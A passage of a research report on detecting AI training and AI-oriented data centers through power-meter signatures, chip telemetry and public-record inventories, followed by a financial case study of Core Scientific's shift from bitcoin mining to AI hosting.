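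Papers disagree about whether power spikes or dips during the exchange of results. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike, but a recording from racks of Nvidia H100s, used as an example in *Switching-Reference Voltage Control*, points to a dip. A detector that looks for a regular cycle should work either way.

Inference shouldn't produce such a regular cycle. A server that answers users keeps adding requests and removing finished ones, so its workload changes from moment to moment. Servers also follow different schedules. Meier and colleagues report that inference's power use can fall by 80% to 90% in under a second, but when one group of chips pauses, others are usually busy.

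The effect of synchronization is very large. If *N* machines fluctuate independently, their combined swing grows only with the square root of *N*, while the swing of synchronized machines grows with *N* itself. Suppose each of the 28,600 machines in a 100 MW mine fluctuates randomly by 5%. The whole mine then fluctuates by

5% ÷ √28,600 ≈ 0.03%

or about 30 kW. That is a thousandth of the 30 MW swing from a training cluster of the same size. Mining machines have no reason to synchronize, because their guesses are independent.

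Traditional industrial loads also lack this kind of internal synchronization, according to *From Barrier to Bridge*. A strong, regular power swing near 1 Hz at a site of unknown type is therefore a good reason to suspect AI training. The absence of one is much less informative, since mines, cloud data centers, inference sites and idle training clusters should all lack it.

### Finding the cycle in a site's power

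*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether an inspector could use this cycle to find undeclared training. In its scenario, a site's owner has promised to run mostly inference, and the inspector measures the incoming supply with a power meter that the owner can't alter.

The study had no recordings from a real data center, so it used five-minute power traces generated with Ko and Zhu's training model and an inference model built for the study. In each simulated site, one main job uses 90% of the peak power, and eight small jobs share the rest. The small jobs are training and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose. The detector must determine whether the main job is training or inference, even though some training always runs in the background.

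The simplest method is to look for one frequency that stands out over the whole five minutes. This works only if the training steps repeat at a nearly constant rate. On a real cluster, a hot chip or a congested cable can slow every step for seconds or hours, making the frequency drift. The better of two simple tests detected 98% of training runs when the frequency didn't drift, but only 23% with a typical drift of 0.4 Hz.

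Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that can follow a changing frequency. It works in three steps:

1. The detector cuts the five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it measures how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz is compared with the middle value for that frame.
3. It searches for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around too much.

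The score of the best path is

score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for jumps) ÷ number of frames

Strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at a frequency to the frame's median, and each jump subtracts one point for every 0.0625 Hz. A steady training cycle scores highly because the path can stay on it. Inference is briefly strong at many frequencies, but no slowly changing path connects those moments. One example inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

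The detector found every undisguised training run when the frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. The threshold allowed a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows without a main training run. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the best result any detector could achieve on the same traces, and their detector was always within 4 percentage points of it.

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site without a main training run. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many windows and raise an alarm only when the total is strong enough. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without a main training run set off an alarm within a day.

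The meter doesn't have to be very advanced. It must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers a whole cycle of a 1 Hz swing, so the high and low parts cancel out. The detection rate fell to 32% with one-second averages. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of frequencies.

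Hourly or 15-minute billing data are therefore useless for this purpose. An inspector would need a suitable meter at the site or, with the utility's cooperation, on the line that supplies it. Metering is much less intrusive than opening the racks, but the inspector must still know about the site and have permission to measure it, so it wouldn't help a researcher looking for unknown AI clusters on a map.

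Fast power meters at several sites might also show whether the sites are training one model together, which a fiber link between them can't prove. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* points out that when one job spans several campuses, the power use of each follows the same cycle. If power at two sites falls and rises together, step after step, it is unlikely to be by chance. This pattern should be weaker with training methods that let each site work alone for longer.

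### Readings from individual chips

The evidence from real hardware is better for single chips and small groups of chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a program to sort them into training, inference and other computing.

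The program was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen before. Always guessing the most common class, training, would have scored 55%. The most recognizable part of training was the brief moment when the chip updates the model's numbers, which uses less power than the rest of the step. The program still scored 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp discarded most of their readings, keeping about 38,000 a second.

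The test was easier than real life because the inference recordings covered only the reading of a user's prompt. They left out the word-by-word writing of an answer, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. The 25 other tasks were basic operations such as sorting and copying data, and none involved mining. A later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), also used an H200, so it doesn't show whether the method works on other chips.

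Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a wider range of hardware with much less frequent readings. Nvidia's chips already report power, temperature, memory use and other measurements. The researchers recorded nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and worked almost as well on chip types left out of its training data.

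These readings come from software that the operator controls, so an inspector could trust them only if the chips had protection against tampering. The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples as training. At a site with 10,000 chips all running inference, it could flag about 300 of them in any half-minute, so an inspector would have to look for large groups of flagged chips instead of reacting to each one.

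| Study | What it measures | Readings per second | Result | Hardware | Mining in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | At least 2 | At least 96% of undisguised training runs, with 1% false alarms | Simulated | None |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 10 million | 97% accuracy for training, inference and other work | One H200 | None |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1 | 98.2% accuracy for training or not | Nine Nvidia types, up to 8 chips at once | 36 runs on Nvidia chips |

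The three results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers asked different questions of different data, so they don't show that one reading a second from a chip works better than ten million. The chip-level results also don't confirm that the method works for a whole building. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power of a single Nvidia A100 by only about 0.4%, because one chip doesn't have to wait for others. The large swings appear only in big clusters, and nobody has yet tested the detector on those.

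### Other causes of a regular cycle

The site-level detector responds to any regular cycle, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues list several possible causes besides training, including scientific programs with a similar rhythm and inference jobs that process large batches of text instead of answering users. The A100's own power controls produced a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, which is within the range the detector searches. An inspector could measure such cycles in advance and list them for each site, but would need access to the equipment.

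An agreement may also allow some training, such as small runs or fine-tuning. The inspector would then have to work out how large a detected run is, which the detector doesn't measure. The largest runs could also have steps too slow for the range of frequencies in the simulations. In Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW run, each step takes about five seconds, which corresponds to 0.2 Hz and is below that range. The inspector could cover lower frequencies by using longer frames.

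Operators can also weaken the signal. The most effective disguise in the simulations required 93% more computing in small-scale training, and the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In 2024, before any of these studies, Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying AI work by its power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide it. The new results are a reason for more optimism, but they come from simulations and small groups of chips, not from cases where a government was trying to hide AI work.

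Large power swings can damage generators and other equipment, so data center owners and utilities want to reduce them. Operators may therefore remove this sign of training without meaning to hide anything. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) confirms that training causes large swings at a real site, but reports that the operator eliminated them. As more operators do this, a smooth load will become weaker evidence that a site isn't training a model.

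None of the three detection studies included a bitcoin mine. Rahman and Tajdari's mining runs used Nvidia chips, which have little in common with the single-purpose machines in a bitcoin mine, and the simulations included no mining. A mine probably lacks the training cycle, but Meier and colleagues warn that the controls of power electronics and cooling equipment can cause oscillations at mines as well as data centers. A few days of fast power readings from a working mine would show how often it sets off the detector.

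## Sorting thousands of sites with public records and statistics

A power meter or a satellite photograph covers one site at a time, and someone has to choose that site first. To estimate a worldwide total, researchers have to sort thousands of data centers using whatever owners, utilities and local governments have published. They have tried a statistical model, a label from a commercial data provider, and detailed study of the largest sites. These methods mainly distinguish AI data centers from cloud data centers. None of them separates training from inference, and they differ greatly in how they treat bitcoin mines.

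### An inventory of 9,946 facilities

Xiaoyu Xie and Sangwon Suh introduced the statistical method in *Identifying AI-oriented data centers and their electricity consumption from facility-level public evidence* (2026), published in the journal *Energy and AI*. Xie and colleagues used it again in November 2026 to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions of AI data centers.

The inventory draws on 14,939 web pages from operators, governments, utilities and other sources. The researchers matched records of the same place and merged buildings on the same campus, which left 9,946 facilities. They also used commercial directories to find sites and check details.

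Screening 2,280 records, about five per site, narrowed the 451 candidates for AI use to 181, less than 2% of the inventory. A site passed only if the records tied AI-specific or AI-optimized equipment or work to that location. A company's general promise to invest in AI would not be enough.

### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both categories. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or genuine. Xie and colleagues had 181 confirmed AI sites but no comparable set of confirmed non-AI sites, because companies often announce AI clusters but rarely announce that a building has no AI chips.

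Treating the other 9,765 or so facilities as non-AI would mislabel any AI sites among them. If a company owns two identical halls full of AI chips but has issued a press release about only one, a model would be trained on the same power, cooling and size labeled once as "AI" and once as "not AI". Over thousands of sites, it would partly learn which owners publicize their facilities.

Positive-unlabeled learning treats the remaining sites as a mixture of AI and non-AI in unknown proportions. Xie and colleagues therefore keep a site without AI evidence as "unresolved", even if it looks like an ordinary computing facility. A simple relationship shows what one can and can't learn from such data:

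share of sites with evidence = share that are AI × chance that an AI site leaves evidence

If 10% of a group of sites have evidence of AI, and half of all AI sites leave such evidence, then 20% of the group are AI sites. If only a fifth of AI sites leave evidence, then 50% are. The records alone don't show which share is correct, but they still allow comparisons between groups. If AI sites are equally likely to leave evidence in two groups, the one with five times the rate of evidence has five times the share of AI sites.

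### Decision trees and enrichment

The model uses six kinds of information: power capacity, rack density, cooling design, liquid cooling, PUE and the facility's scale. It consists of decision trees, which sort sites with a series of simple questions, such as whether the power capacity is above a certain number of megawatts. A gradient-boosted model has many small trees, built one at a time so that each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

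Such a model can detect combinations of features that are more informative than each feature alone. A site with only liquid cooling could be a small scientific supercomputer, and one with only high power could be a cloud campus, but a site with both is more likely to be for AI. Xie and colleagues condensed these combinations into threshold rules that a person can read and apply to the whole inventory.

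They measure how well a rule works by its enrichment:

enrichment = share of known AI sites among those the rule selects ÷ share of known AI sites among all sites tested

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 sites, of which 20 are known AI sites. A rule that requires more than 50 MW and liquid cooling selects 40 sites, including 8 of the known ones. The share of known AI sites is 8 ÷ 40 = 20% among the selected sites and 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% overall, so the enrichment is 20% ÷ 2% = 10.

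| Invented example | All 1,000 sites | The 40 selected sites | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI sites | 20 (2%) | 8 (20%) | 10 |
| Actual AI sites, if half leave evidence | 40 (4%) | 16 (40%) | 10 |
| Actual AI sites, if a quarter leave evidence | 80 (8%) | 32 (80%) | 10 |

The ratio stays the same because the unknown chance of leaving evidence cancels out. That makes enrichment a sensible measure for this kind of data, but it also means a high enrichment doesn't show how often the rule is right. If half of AI sites leave evidence, 24 of the 40 selected sites aren't AI sites, but if only a quarter do, that number falls to 8. The rule also misses 12 of the 20 known AI sites, so its recall (the share of known AI sites it finds) is 40%.

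The cancellation depends on AI sites being equally likely to leave evidence whether or not the rule selects them, which is doubtful. A company that publishes details of its liquid cooling may also be more likely to mention its AI chips. Suppose that half of the AI sites the rule selects leave evidence, but only a fifth of the others do. The 8 known AI sites among the 40 selected would then represent 16 actual ones, and the 12 known elsewhere would represent 60. AI sites would make up 40% of the selected sites and 7.6% of all sites, so the rule would still be useful, but its enrichment would be about 5 instead of 10.

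Xie and colleagues tested the rules on companies left out of the training data. This was a sensible precaution because large companies repeat their building designs and often describe them in the same words. If one Meta campus were in the training data and another in the test data, the model could do well by recognizing Meta's designs and wording. To do well on new companies, it has to find features that AI sites share across owners.

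The researchers also checked recall, ran placebo tests, examined the effect of missing data and reviewed cases by hand. The missing-data check matters because few owners publish their rack density, and a model could end up treating any published figure as a sign of AI. The main text of the 2026 emissions paper gives no results for these checks and refers readers to the earlier paper for validation. Readers therefore can't tell from that text whether a typical rule doubles the share of known AI sites or multiplies it by 20. Xie and colleagues describe the model as a way to enrich the evidence rather than a definite AI/non-AI classifier.

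### What the inclusion weights mean

Some sites are close to the boundary between AI-oriented and unresolved. Instead of counting all of their power or none of it, Xie and colleagues give them weights. They add a moderate amount of simulated noise, sort the site again, and repeat this 5,000 times:

weight = number of trials in which the site falls in the AI group ÷ 5,000

If a 50 MW site falls in the AI group in 3,000 trials (again an invented case), its weight is 0.6 and it adds 30 MW to the total. Confirmed sites have a weight of 1.

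The weight measures how stable the classification is under noise. Xie and colleagues warn against reading a weight of 0.6 as a 60% chance that the site is for AI. If a rule is wrong about a certain kind of building, it can be wrong in nearly every trial, and the building will get a weight close to 1. More trials would make the weight more precise but no more accurate.

The weight also doesn't measure the share of a site's electricity that goes to AI, so a 200 MW cloud campus with one confirmed 50 MW AI hall could get a weight of 1 and count as 200 MW. Errors like this make the total too high, while AI sites that leave no evidence and fit no rule make it too low, and nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out.

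### The estimate of 13.8 gigawatts

With these methods, Xie and colleagues estimate that the world had 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024. The United States had 9.2 GW of it, or 67%, with the most in Texas (1.9 GW), Virginia (1.8 GW) and Tennessee (1.1 GW).

Each site's power figure comes from the highest-ranked source available on a fixed list of nine. A reported figure for IT power or a validated figure for the whole site comes first. Otherwise, the researchers estimate power from the number of racks, the floor area or other clues, and use a count of AI chips only near the end of the list. Taking the largest available figure instead would bias the total upward. When they calculate electricity use, the researchers also allow for new sites filling up gradually, so a site that takes three years to reach its full load counts at one third of that load in its first year.

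Xie and colleagues estimate that AI-oriented sites used 57.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, with a range of 54.8 to 59.1. That range looks narrow for an inventory in which most sites are unresolved. It covers uncertainty about such things as opening dates, load and PUE, but not about which sites are for AI. If wrongly included sites accounted for 10% of the electricity, the estimate would be 5.7 TWh too high, which is more than the range's full width of 4.3 TWh.

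The definition makes such errors hard to detect. A facility is AI-oriented if there is direct evidence of AI at the site or if its recorded infrastructure satisfies the model's rules. By this definition, a cloud data center with dense racks and liquid cooling could be AI-oriented without running any AI. The projection for 2030 includes 391 AI-oriented facilities, but only 181 sites passed the test for direct evidence, so at least 210 seem to have qualified through the rules.

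Tennessee's figure of 1.1 GW for 2024 is worth checking. The state's best-known AI site at the time, xAI's Colossus, had a published capacity of 300 MW in October 2025, so most of the total would have to come from other sites, from cloud campuses counted in full, or from capacity that opened later than the inventory assumes. Some of that capacity may well be real, but an analyst should look at the individual sites before relying on the state total.

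The American share also depends on how much each country publishes. American counties put building and air quality permits online, and many other governments don't, so the same kind of site is more likely to appear in public records in Texas than in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's database has a similar bias. It covered about 60 sites in July 2026, and only three were Chinese, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). The United States probably has most of the world's AI capacity, but agreement between two sources that both rely on public records is weak support for a figure as exact as 67%.

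### Could bitcoin mines be in the inventory?

Xie and colleagues don't mention bitcoin mines in the main text of their paper, so it isn't clear whether they removed them. Two directories they cite include mines. Data Center Map's *About our Data* lists "select crypto miners" among the operators it tracks, and Baxtel advertises "unique depth" in crypto markets. Baxtel also says it doesn't track tenants, so its data wouldn't show that a mining company had leased a hall to an AI developer.

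Other providers label cryptomining sites, which makes mines easier to remove. Wood Mackenzie's *Data center dataset schema and definitions* has a yes-or-no field for cryptomining. Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* describes a commercial database of over 13,000 facilities with crypto as one of its categories.

A mine that did get into the inventory could be hard for the model to recognize. The model uses six kinds of information, and a large liquid-cooled mine resembles an AI site in four of them: high power capacity, dense racks, liquid cooling and a very low PUE. The best ways to tell the two apart from records are backup generators, internal network and construction cost, and the model uses none of these.

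Such errors may be rare, because miners seldom publish rack densities or PUEs, so many mines may lack the information that a rule needs. The researchers' manual checks could also have caught obvious errors. But mines are large enough that even a few errors would matter. If a tenth of the 10,275 MW that EIA found at 101 American mines were counted in the AI-oriented class at full weight, it would add about 1 GW, or 11% of the American total.

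Testing the rules on a list of known Bitcoin mines would settle much of this, because mines are among the few sites that researchers can confidently label as non-AI. The test would have to exclude mines that have begun converting to AI, or it would count correct answers as mistakes.

### Aterio's AI label

Aterio, a company that sells data on American data centers, recently added a field that classifies each site by its main use, with AI as one of the options. Golden and colleagues, who studied the effects of AI on the power grid, say theirs is the first study to use it. They got the locations, owners, history and capacity of 3,862 data centers from Aterio's dataset.

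Developers seldom reveal where their AI models run, so the researchers linked each model to its developer, and each developer to all the AI-labeled data centers it operated or had under contract. In one part of the study, a utility's whole service area counted as exposed to AI if it contained at least one of these sites. A single wrong label could therefore put a utility in the wrong group, and the study covered only 72 utilities.

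Golden and colleagues acknowledge that the links are imperfect, since a developer may train a model in another company's cloud or spread inference over different sites. They linked Anthropic to Google because of the two companies' cloud partnership. That link would miss a lot of Anthropic's computing today. The second-largest site in Epoch AI's public database, *Data centers*, is a 1,037 MW campus in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses.

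The researchers could confirm the training locations of a few models from public reports. GPT-4 was trained in West Des Moines, Iowa, and PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma. When they repeated part of the analysis with only confirmed locations, the effect of AI remained but was smaller. They expected this from a stricter definition, but it is a little surprising because removing wrongly labeled sites should usually make a real effect clearer.

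Golden and colleagues describe the label without explaining how Aterio assigns it or how often it is wrong. A single label for a site's main use can't describe a mixed campus. If the label records a data center's current use, it could also be wrong for 2021 to 2023, the years of the study's power plant data. Mines are less of a problem in this study because it covers only data centers linked to Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. That restriction probably also excludes many converted mines that serve other AI companies.

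The capacity figures are partly estimates too. Aterio's *About our Data Centers Dataset* says the company estimates power from a building's size, provider and location, among other variables. The dataset also includes projects that have only been announced, so a researcher has to remove unbuilt projects before adding up AI-labeled capacity. Aterio counted 169.65 GW of American data center capacity announced in 2025, more than 18 times Xie and colleagues' figure for all American AI-oriented capacity in 2024.

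### Epoch AI's site-by-site vetting

Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and checks each one against photographs, permits and company documents. Its researchers include a planned site only if construction has started and they think the owner has a significant chance of finishing it. They mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024.

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. Liang reports roughly 27% coverage in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44%, across 86 sites, by September. The estimate for December 3, 2026, is 46%. The database now has 99 sites, up from 96 in the version mentioned earlier, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. Much of this growth comes from researchers finding or adding sites, so it doesn't show how fast AI capacity itself is growing.

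Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the computing power in its database with a separate estimate of all the AI chips that companies have sold:

coverage = AI computing power in the database ÷ AI computing power of all deployed chips

This is a big advantage over an inventory built only from public records, because chip sales give an independent estimate of how much is missing. The estimate is still rough, since a confidence interval of 30% to 79% means the world's total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what is in the database.

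Epoch AI admits that many sites below 100 MW may be missing, and together they could hold a significant amount of AI computing power. It often can't find out who uses a site or how much of it they use. When it doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from the owner and the opening date. For a Google data center that began operating in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own AI chips. If some of the power it attributes to AI runs ordinary servers, the chip count will be too high.

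Epoch AI has tested its power estimates more openly than its identification of AI sites. Its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates it had for comparison. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the model's errors at new sites could be larger. Testing it on unseen companies, as Xie and colleagues did with their rules, would be a stricter check.

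A Bitcoin mine is unlikely to stay in Epoch AI's database for long, because a person examines every site and the definition requires hardware specialized for AI. But a small team can study only dozens of sites a year this way, while a set of rules can sort thousands in seconds.

| | Xie and colleagues | Aterio's label in Golden and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 9,946 worldwide, 181 with direct evidence of AI | 3,862 in the United States | 99, mostly in the United States |
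| What makes a site AI | Direct evidence or the model's rules | Aterio's judgment of its main use | Hardware specialized for AI |
| Bitcoin mines | Not discussed in the main text | Mostly excluded by the choice of owners | Excluded by definition |
| Likely to miss | AI sites with little public information | AI in mixed sites and at other companies | Smaller, older and obscure sites |

The three sources aren't fully independent. Epoch AI learned about one of its sites, the Goodnight data center, from Aterio, and all three depend to some extent on what companies choose to announce. A company that announces little could be missing from all of them, so agreement between their lists is weaker evidence that they are complete than it seems.

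### Comparing the totals

Xie and colleagues measure electrical capacity, while Epoch AI's coverage figure is based on computing power, and there is no fixed ratio for converting one to the other. In Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power and the New Carlisle campus has about 790, because the sites use different chips.

Even a rough conversion shows a large gap, though. If the sites missing from Epoch AI's database used as much power for their computing as those in it, the world's AI data centers would have a total facility power of about

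20.4 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 44 GW

in late 2026. The missing sites probably have older and less efficient chips on average, which would make the true figure higher. Xie and colleagues project only 48.5 GW for 2030, based on the expansion plans that companies have disclosed. Epoch AI's confidence interval allows for a total as low as 26 GW, so the two sources don't strictly contradict each other. But if its central estimate is about right, AI data centers already have nearly as much capacity as Xie and colleagues expect four years from now. The likeliest explanation is that a lot of AI capacity is still among the unresolved sites, or isn't in the inventory at all.

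## Core Scientific's conversion of bitcoin mines to AI hosting

Inventories of AI sites go out of date as mining companies rebuild, and Core Scientific is the best-documented case. As a public company, it must publish quarterly accounts, and these cover the change from its first AI contract to the planned end of mining. The accounts help distinguish AI from mining and show roughly when AI replaced it, but they don't help distinguish training from inference, because the tenant decides what to run.

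### From bankruptcy to AI landlord

Core Scientific has built and run bitcoin mines since 2017 and emerged from bankruptcy on January 23, 2024. In February it agreed to provide 16 MW in Austin, Texas, to CoreWeave, which rents AI computing power to other companies. CoreWeave signed up for another 200 MW in June 2024 and then used a series of options to reach about 590 MW by early 2025.

AI tenants pay far more per megawatt than mining earns. In 2025 Core Scientific ran an average of about 150,000 of its own mining machines, which would draw 450 to 525 MW at 3 to 3.5 kW each. They brought in $229 million, or roughly $0.5 million per megawatt, and more than half of that went to electricity. In July 2026 the company was billing for 437 MW of AI hosting, worth about $635 million a year (Core Scientific, 2026), or $1.45 million per megawatt. The tenant also pays for its own electricity.

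CoreWeave then agreed to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, on July 7, 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the merger on October 30. The lease continued, and Core Scientific was still working to bring capacity online for CoreWeave (Kong 2025, *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results*). An analyst who had attributed all of Core Scientific's power to CoreWeave after the July announcement would have counted sites that CoreWeave never owned, many of them full of mining machines.

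AMD, which designs AI chips, became Core Scientific's second tenant in 2026, when it signed 15-year leases for about 530 MW at five sites. This brought the total under lease to about 1.1 GW. AMD's leases don't start until 2027, according to *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026), so CoreWeave still rents all the capacity that Core Scientific bills for.

On November 5, Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, told investors that he expected the company to finish exiting bitcoin mining by December 31, 2026. In May, the company had expected one or two mining sites to be running at the end of the year, according to MarketBeat (2026). Ehsan points out that in its written announcement the company gives no date and promises only to convert the remaining mines as circumstances allow, so the deadline is a statement of intent.

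### What a conversion keeps and what it replaces

The most valuable things a conversion keeps are the land, the substation and the contract with the utility. Some sites also have useful fiber. A recent purchase gives an idea of what land and power are worth. Core Scientific paid about $233 million for land and power in Hunt County, Texas, where it expects about 430 MW of gross power:

$233 million ÷ 430 MW ≈ $540,000 per megawatt

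That is slightly more than the $500,000 per megawatt that Pilz and Heim reported for the cheapest complete mines. An AI developer would therefore pay a lot for a miner's existing large grid connection, even if it could use none of the buildings on the site.

Core Scientific has to remove its mining machines because they can only mine bitcoin. The AI chips that replace them belong to CoreWeave, so an analyst won't find them among Core Scientific's property. Core Scientific also needs new power distribution, cooling and backup equipment between the substation and the racks. CoreWeave pays for most of this too, and in the last quarter of 2025 it funded $226 million of the $279 million that Core Scientific spent on construction and equipment.

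It is less clear how much of the old buildings survives. Core Scientific's corrected accounts suggest that it decided to demolish a lot of what it had built, although it tells investors that it typically designed its mines as "powered shells" to high data center standards, so that they could adapt to denser computers. Converting such a building might be mostly a refit, in which case satellite photographs would show little change.

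### The demolition restatement

In March 2026 Core Scientific announced that investors should no longer rely on several of its earlier financial statements. When a company commits to demolishing a building, it has to reduce the building's recorded value to what it is still worth and report the loss, called an impairment. Core Scientific had instead kept the old value on its books as part of the investment in its new data centers.

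Suppose a company decides to demolish a mining hall recorded at $10 million and replace it with a $100 million AI hall. The decision makes the old hall worthless, so the accounts should show a $10 million loss and a $100 million hall. With Core Scientific's error, they would show no loss and a $110 million hall, as if the old building had become part of the new one.

The company found the error in its 2025 quarterly accounts while preparing its annual accounts and changing auditors, then found it in its 2024 accounts too. The corrected figures include impairments of $122.9 million for 2024 and $11.4 million for 2025. The 2024 impairment equals 28% of the value of the property and equipment the company had left at the end of that year. Revenue and cash flow didn't change, so the correction mattered less to investors than its size suggests. But the impairments are strong evidence that Core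 Scientific was replacing mining facilities, not just putting new computers in them.

The corrections also help date the decision. Of the $122.9 million, $25.6 million belongs to the last quarter of 2024. Core Scientific says the error didn't affect the third quarter on its own, and it isn't restating the first quarter. The remaining $97.3 million therefore most likely belongs to the second quarter, when CoreWeave signed its 200 MW contract. This fits Core Scientific's expectation that it will generally commit to demolition when a customer signs.

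All of the 2025 impairment falls in the last quarter. The earlier 2025 accounts were probably wrong mainly because they still included mining assets that Core Scientific should have written down in 2024.

An impairment shows that the owner has made a decision, but a hall that the company has committed to demolishing may stand for months with machines still running inside. The information also came too late for readers of the original 2024 accounts, who would have missed most of these losses and could easily have concluded that the old halls were being reused. Photographs of the sites could have corrected that impression long before March 2026.

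Later impairments are harder to interpret. Core Scientific recorded another $266.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the 2024 figure. It may have committed more mines to demolition, perhaps before it had tenants for them, since MarketBeat reports that it was investing ahead of leases. But the company also writes down mining machines when they lose value, for example after a large fall in bitcoin's price, which could explain some of the loss.

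### Old mines and new sites

Core Scientific had ten data centers in seven states at the end of 2025. The table combines the two in Dalton, Georgia.

| Site | Gross power (MW) | Progress toward AI hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 394 | Billing CoreWeave since 2025 |
| Pecos, Texas | 300 | Planned, with a very large expansion |
| Dalton, Georgia | 195 | First phase complete by May 2026, second due by early 2027 |
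| Calvert City, Kentucky | 150 | Planned |
| Marble, North Carolina | 117 | Complete by May 2026 |
| Muskogee, Oklahoma | 100 | New development for AI hosting |
| Grand Forks, North Dakota | 100 | Planned |
| Auburn, Alabama | 50 | Planned |
| Austin, Texas | 20 | Billing CoreWeave since 2024 |
| **Total** | **1,426** | |

Muskogee is a new site rather than a converted mine. Hunt County, which Core Scientific added in 2026, is also new. An analyst estimating how much AI capacity came from old mines should exclude both, even though a former mining company owns them. The difference is easy to see in photographs, because a new site begins as open land and a conversion begins with sheds and a substation.

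The distinction will become less clear at Pecos. Core Scientific plans an expansion of 1.5 GW there, so the original 300 MW may end up as a fifth of the campus or less. Most of the site would then be new construction, but without the mine the company might never have had the land or the relationship with the utility.

Core Scientific also has to add capacity, not only convert what it has, to fulfill AMD's leases. AMD has agreed to take 530 MW, but Core Scientific had only 330 MW left to lease at the end of 2025, so at least 200 MW has to come from new sites or expansions of old ones.

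### From 1,426 MW to 243 MW

Core Scientific's headline figure of 1,426 MW is gross power and includes capacity set aside for future use. Its leasable power was 920 MW:

920 ÷ 1,426 ≈ 65%

Cooling and electrical losses account for much of the difference, but probably not all of it. With a PUE of 1.3, 1,426 MW would support about 1,097 MW of computers, 177 MW more than the company counts as leasable. Core Scientific defines leasable power as the "non-redundant" load its sites can support, so some of the 177 MW is probably spare capacity.

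CoreWeave had leased 590 MW of the 920 MW, but a lease can begin years before the computers arrive. Core Scientific counts power as billable once service has started and the customer is paying, and it had only 120 MW of billable power at the end of 2025. AllMind AI's *CORZ Q1 2026 Earnings Call* gives 243 MW for early May.

| Measure | MW | Share of gross power at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross power, end of 2025 | 1,426 | 100% |
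| Leasable power, end of 2025 | 920 | 65% |
| Leased power, end of 2025 | 590 | 41% |
| Billed power, end of 2025 | 120 | 8% |
| Billed power, May 2026 | 243 | 17% |
| Billed power, November 2026 | 485 | 34% |

In May, a tenant was paying Core Scientific for only 243 MW. An analyst who treated all the gross power as working AI capacity would have overstated it almost sixfold. The company's announcement that month also included a "pipeline" of 4.5 GW, more than 18 times the amount it was billing for.

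Core Scientific has also reported "energized" power, a measure between leased and billed power that counts the electricity available to the new halls. In early March it had energized about 350 MW but was billing for just under 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It then began to report only billed power. Someone comparing the 350 MW energized in March with the 243 MW billed in May could have thought the company was losing AI capacity when it was gaining it quickly.

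Tenants in large colocation deals commonly have to pay for their capacity whether they use it or not, so a bill for 243 MW doesn't prove that the chips are drawing 243 MW. Billed power is still the best of these measures for estimating how many chips a site can hold. It refers to IT power, so there is no need to divide it by the PUE.

### Denton

Denton, near Dallas, is the largest of the sites by gross power. The city's utility had agreed to supply it with 394 MW by the end of 2025. If Denton had the same ratio of leasable to gross power as the whole company, it could support about

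394 × 0.65 ≈ 254 MW

of AI computers. A second estimate uses only CoreWeave's sites. Ehsan reports that CoreWeave is paying for capacity at five campuses. These are probably Austin, Dalton, Denton, Marble and Muskogee, which had 826 MW of gross power between them. CoreWeave's 590 MW is 71% of that, which would give Denton about 281 MW. The true figure is probably somewhere near this range, and well below 394 MW.

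The company's totals also show roughly when the AI capacity arrived. Core Scientific attributes its 2025 growth in hosting revenue mainly to Denton and Marble. At the end of that year it was billing for 120 MW. Austin's contract covers 16 MW, so Denton and Marble together had at most about 104 MW. Denton therefore had AI tenants on no more than about a quarter of its gross power, and probably much less.

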